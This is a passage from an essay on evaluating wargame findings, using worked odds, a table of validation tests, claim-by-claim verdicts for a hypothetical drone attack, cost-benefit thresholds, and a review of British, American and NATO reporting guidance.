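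The starting odds matter just as much. If an AI found the plan by searching millions of possibilities in a flawed simulator, the evaluator might start with odds of 1 to 20 that it is an insight. Passing both tests multiplies those odds by at most 16, to 4 to 5, so an exploit would still be slightly more likely.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the first Blue player was careless. Suppose the evaluator starts with odds of 1 to 4 to 1 for insight, rule exploit and opponent exploit. An opponent exploit doesn't need the faulty rule, so it would survive the replay as often as an insight would. The odds after the replay are then 2 to 1 to 2, which gives insight only a 40 per cent chance. If an opponent exploit would beat a prepared player 10 per cent of the time, Red's win against the prepared player changes the odds to 12 to 3 to 2 and raises the chance of insight to 71 per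 cent. The evaluator needs both tests because the replay mostly rules out the faulty rule, while the game against the prepared player mostly rules out carelessness.

All these probabilities are judgements, so the evaluator should write them down before each test and then redo the calculation with less favourable ones. If a rule exploit would survive the replay 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the final odds in the simpler calculation fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If such a small adjustment changes the conclusion, the evaluator should say so.

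### What each test can tell

| Test | If the win survives | If it doesn't | Cost | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new dice | Luck probably didn't decide it | The first result was probably a fluke | Low on a computer, high with players | Thinking that many reruns check the rules |
| Replay with a corrected rule | The win didn't need that rule | The win needed it, or the correction added a flaw | Usually low | Clearing every rule because one was harmless |
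| New plans under corrected rules | The idea still works when both sides adapt | The idea is poor, or its designer adapted slowly | High | Crediting the old plan with a new plan's win |
| Different values for uncertain numbers | The win holds across the range tried | The win depends on a number that someone may be able to measure | Low on a computer | Reading the share of wins as a probability |
| Second model | The first model's peculiarities probably weren't the cause | The models differ in some way that matters | Moderate to high | Treating models that share an error as independent |
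| Informed opponent | Nobody found a reply | A reply exists | Days or weeks of preparation | Assuming that an unbeatable plan is realistic |
| Handicap | The win didn't need that advantage | The advantage mattered, or the player had no time to adapt | Moderate | Thinking that one handicap makes the contest fair |
| Expert review | Experts know of no obstacle | They found an obstacle, or disliked an unfamiliar idea | Low | Confusing "unfamiliar" with "impossible" |
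| Live trial | Real equipment can do it under the trial's rules | The equipment or the safety rules prevented it | Very high | Forgetting what the safety rules excluded |
| Later war | The method can work in some real conditions | It failed in those conditions | Little, but nobody can schedule it | Taking a similar outcome as proof that the game was accurate |

It usually makes sense to run the easy tests first, but a test is a waste of time if its result would be the same under either explanation. For the drone attack, the evaluator would learn much less from another hundred reruns with new dice than from one afternoon of flying a drone near a jammer.

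### Four verdicts for separate claims

Odds help the evaluator, but a commander also needs to know what is wrong with a plan or when it would work. Four verdicts cover most cases.

The first verdict is "artifact", and the evaluator should name the defect. This verdict means the game doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. An opponent exploit gets the verdict "weakness of this opponent", along with a description of the reply that beats it. "Sound under stated conditions" means the claim has passed tests that could have exposed the likely errors, and the conditions should be specific enough for someone to notice when they no longer hold. "Undecided" should always come with the measurement that would settle the matter.

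NAVTAG's clock trick was an artifact, the ring attack exploited a weakness in KataGo, and move 37 seems sound within Go. The 2002 strike on Blue's fleet remains undecided without the simulation's logs.

The drone attack, like the marsh raid, needs a separate verdict for each of its claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks can park within range of the base unnoticed | Sound while guards keep their present patrols | Staff drove the route and parked there for an hour |
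| Drones can reach and hit parked aircraft | Undecided | The game ignored jamming, so someone should fly the drones against the base's jammers |
| One attack destroys nearly all the tankers | Weakness of this opponent | The first player parked them in one row, while the prepared player spread them out and lost half |
| Losing half the tankers keeps Blue's fighters from the front | Sound if no replacements arrive within a week | Planners checked the distances and fuel |
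| Red can repeat the attack every night | Artifact | The game replaced Red's drones without charge |

If the whole plan got a single verdict, "sound" would lead Red to expect attacks every night, and "artifact" would lead Blue to ignore the trucks. Separate verdicts for each part also show which part should be tested next.

An evaluator who is fairly confident in every claim behind a plan can be much too confident in the plan itself. The evaluator can check this by multiplying the probabilities of the claims. If a plan needs three independent claims to be true and each has an 80 per cent chance, the plan has only about a 51 per cent chance of working. For the whole plan to have an 80 per cent chance, each claim would need about a 93 per cent chance.

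### When to act on uncertain evidence

Blue doesn't have to wait for a final verdict before acting. It should act when the odds that the attack would work are higher than this ratio:

loss from acting if the attack wouldn't work ÷ net gain from acting if it would

Suppose Blue can spread out its tankers for $2 million a year, which would save $1 billion worth of aircraft if Red made an attack that would otherwise succeed. Blue thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that Red will try it this year. If the attack would work, the precaution saves $20 million on average, for a net gain of $18 million. If it wouldn't, Blue wastes $2 million. So the precaution is worth taking if the odds that the attack would work are better than 2 to 18, or 1 to 9. The evaluator's starting odds of 1 to 4 were already good enough before anyone had run a test.

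Now suppose Blue is impressed enough to consider rebuilding part of its own air force around drones launched from trucks. Rebuilding would cost $10 billion. It would bring benefits worth $12 billion if the method works and nothing if it doesn't. Blue would therefore gain $2 billion or lose $10 billion, so it needs odds better than 5 to 1 that the method works. Even at 4 to 1, rebuilding would lose $400 million on average.

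A trial against real jammers would be a much better use of money. If the trial were certain to give the right answer, Blue could rebuild only if the method worked. At odds of 4 to 1 that it works, Blue would have an 80 per cent chance of gaining $2 billion, so the trial would be worth up to $1.6 billion. A real trial would be less certain and therefore worth less, but it would probably also cost far less than $1.6 billion.

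The same evidence can therefore justify both moving some aircraft tomorrow and refusing to buy a new force. A wider search before Midway would have required few resources, while the US Army's tank destroyers required many more. But precautions can have hidden drawbacks. If spreading out the tankers makes them slower to refuel or easier for saboteurs to reach, Blue should account for that before treating the precaution as a small commitment.

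### What official guidance asks for

Even a careful verdict can lose its conditions before it reaches the decision-maker. Official guidance covers this problem unevenly. In its 2017 handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests that a report on a game cover the findings, possible improvements to the game and anything that should influence later events. It doesn't suggest a separate section on limitations, but it does tell designers of analytical games to list their assumptions, and it asks for a record of each decision and the reasons for it.

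The newest British guidance, *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, is stricter. This booklet comes from the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, which runs strategic games for UK Defence and expects the framework to become the standard there. The final report must include any necessary caveats and an assessment of the findings' quality, validity and confidence. Analysts must also separate unverified first impressions from findings they have checked. In a presentation on the framework, the Hub tells analysts to compare each finding with lessons from operations, training, history, allies and adversaries.

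But the framework does not specifically require a list of artifacts. It also has analysts show preliminary findings to the sponsor "for validation" before they write the report. The sponsor can then correct factual mistakes, but can also press for gentler wording. Keeping both the preliminary and final findings would let a later reader see what changed.

Congress's auditors at GAO found in *Defense Analysis* (2023) that the United States had no common standard for reporting wargame data. The Department of Defense was using ten quality frameworks, which had 13 principles in common. A 2022 memorandum from the deputy secretary of defense, though, required analysis for the department's top leaders, including wargames, to be "transparent, robust, and well-designed". An evaluator could reasonably take "transparent" to include disclosing known artifacts. GAO recommended that the department set requirements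 or standards for reporting wargame data, and the department agreed. As of December 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open because the department had given no update on the study it had funded.

Reports should also say who ran the game and what they had to gain. Officials at one US command told the auditors about a game run by an aerospace contractor and wondered whether the company was using it to promote systems it sold.

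Much of the other guidance is professional advice, not official policy. The *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, edited by Markley (2015) for the US Army War College, and the *War Gamers' Handbook*, edited by Burns for the US Naval War College, carry notices that their views may not be official, as does NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*. The NATO handbook advises staff to record the reasoning behind each ruling as well as the result. It also repeats the usual warning that wargames can't validate anything by themselves. A game can still support firm conclusions about itself, such as that its drones ignored jamming.

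Weuve and colleagues want analysts to examine how far a game's results represent real problems and how far they are artifacts of the game itself. They treat the conclusion "game validated the concept" as a failure of analysis, and say that games raise issues rather than provide lessons. In the essay they print, Rubel asks umpires to keep track of the major assumptions behind their rulings, because senior readers probably can't tell which results depend on a bad assumption.

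Rubel also describes an artifact that could easily be left out of a summary of results. In one large game, a single symbol on the players' shared map sometimes stood for several Red units, but nobody had told the players. The umpires also fell behind, so some units that Blue had destroyed stayed on the map. Blue's commanders stopped trusting the map altogether. A report that recorded only their distrust would have made it look like a problem with real command systems. Rubel adds that Control commonly distorts games by skipping ahead in time and assuming what the players would have decided, and that few reports, if any, disclose this.

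Readers may also want to know whose conclusion they are reading. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* quotes Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute. She pointed out that participants can take different lessons from the same game and recommended pairing game results with other research.

A good finding on the drone attack would be: "Red's drones destroyed half of Blue's tankers, even though the Blue player knew the plan. The game didn't model jamming, so we don't know whether real drones would reach the aircraft. Blue should spread out its tankers now and test the drones against its jammers before buying any." A commander who reads nothing else will still see the main limitation, which is missing from a shorter finding such as "The game validated drone attacks on air bases."

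Someone also has to act on the finding. In an interview for Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Strategies unveiled* (2025), a member of the UK wargaming staff distinguishes lessons about a game's mechanics from lessons about the wider world, and says that every lesson needs an owner. The game's designer should deal with the free replacement drones, and the base commander with the parked tankers. A Russian naval game of 1902–03 shows what can happen when no one acts on a lesson. Its report warned that Japan's best strategy was a surprise attack on the Russian fleet, but the admiral who had umpired the game apparently paid no attention, and Japan attacked Port Arthur in February 1904.
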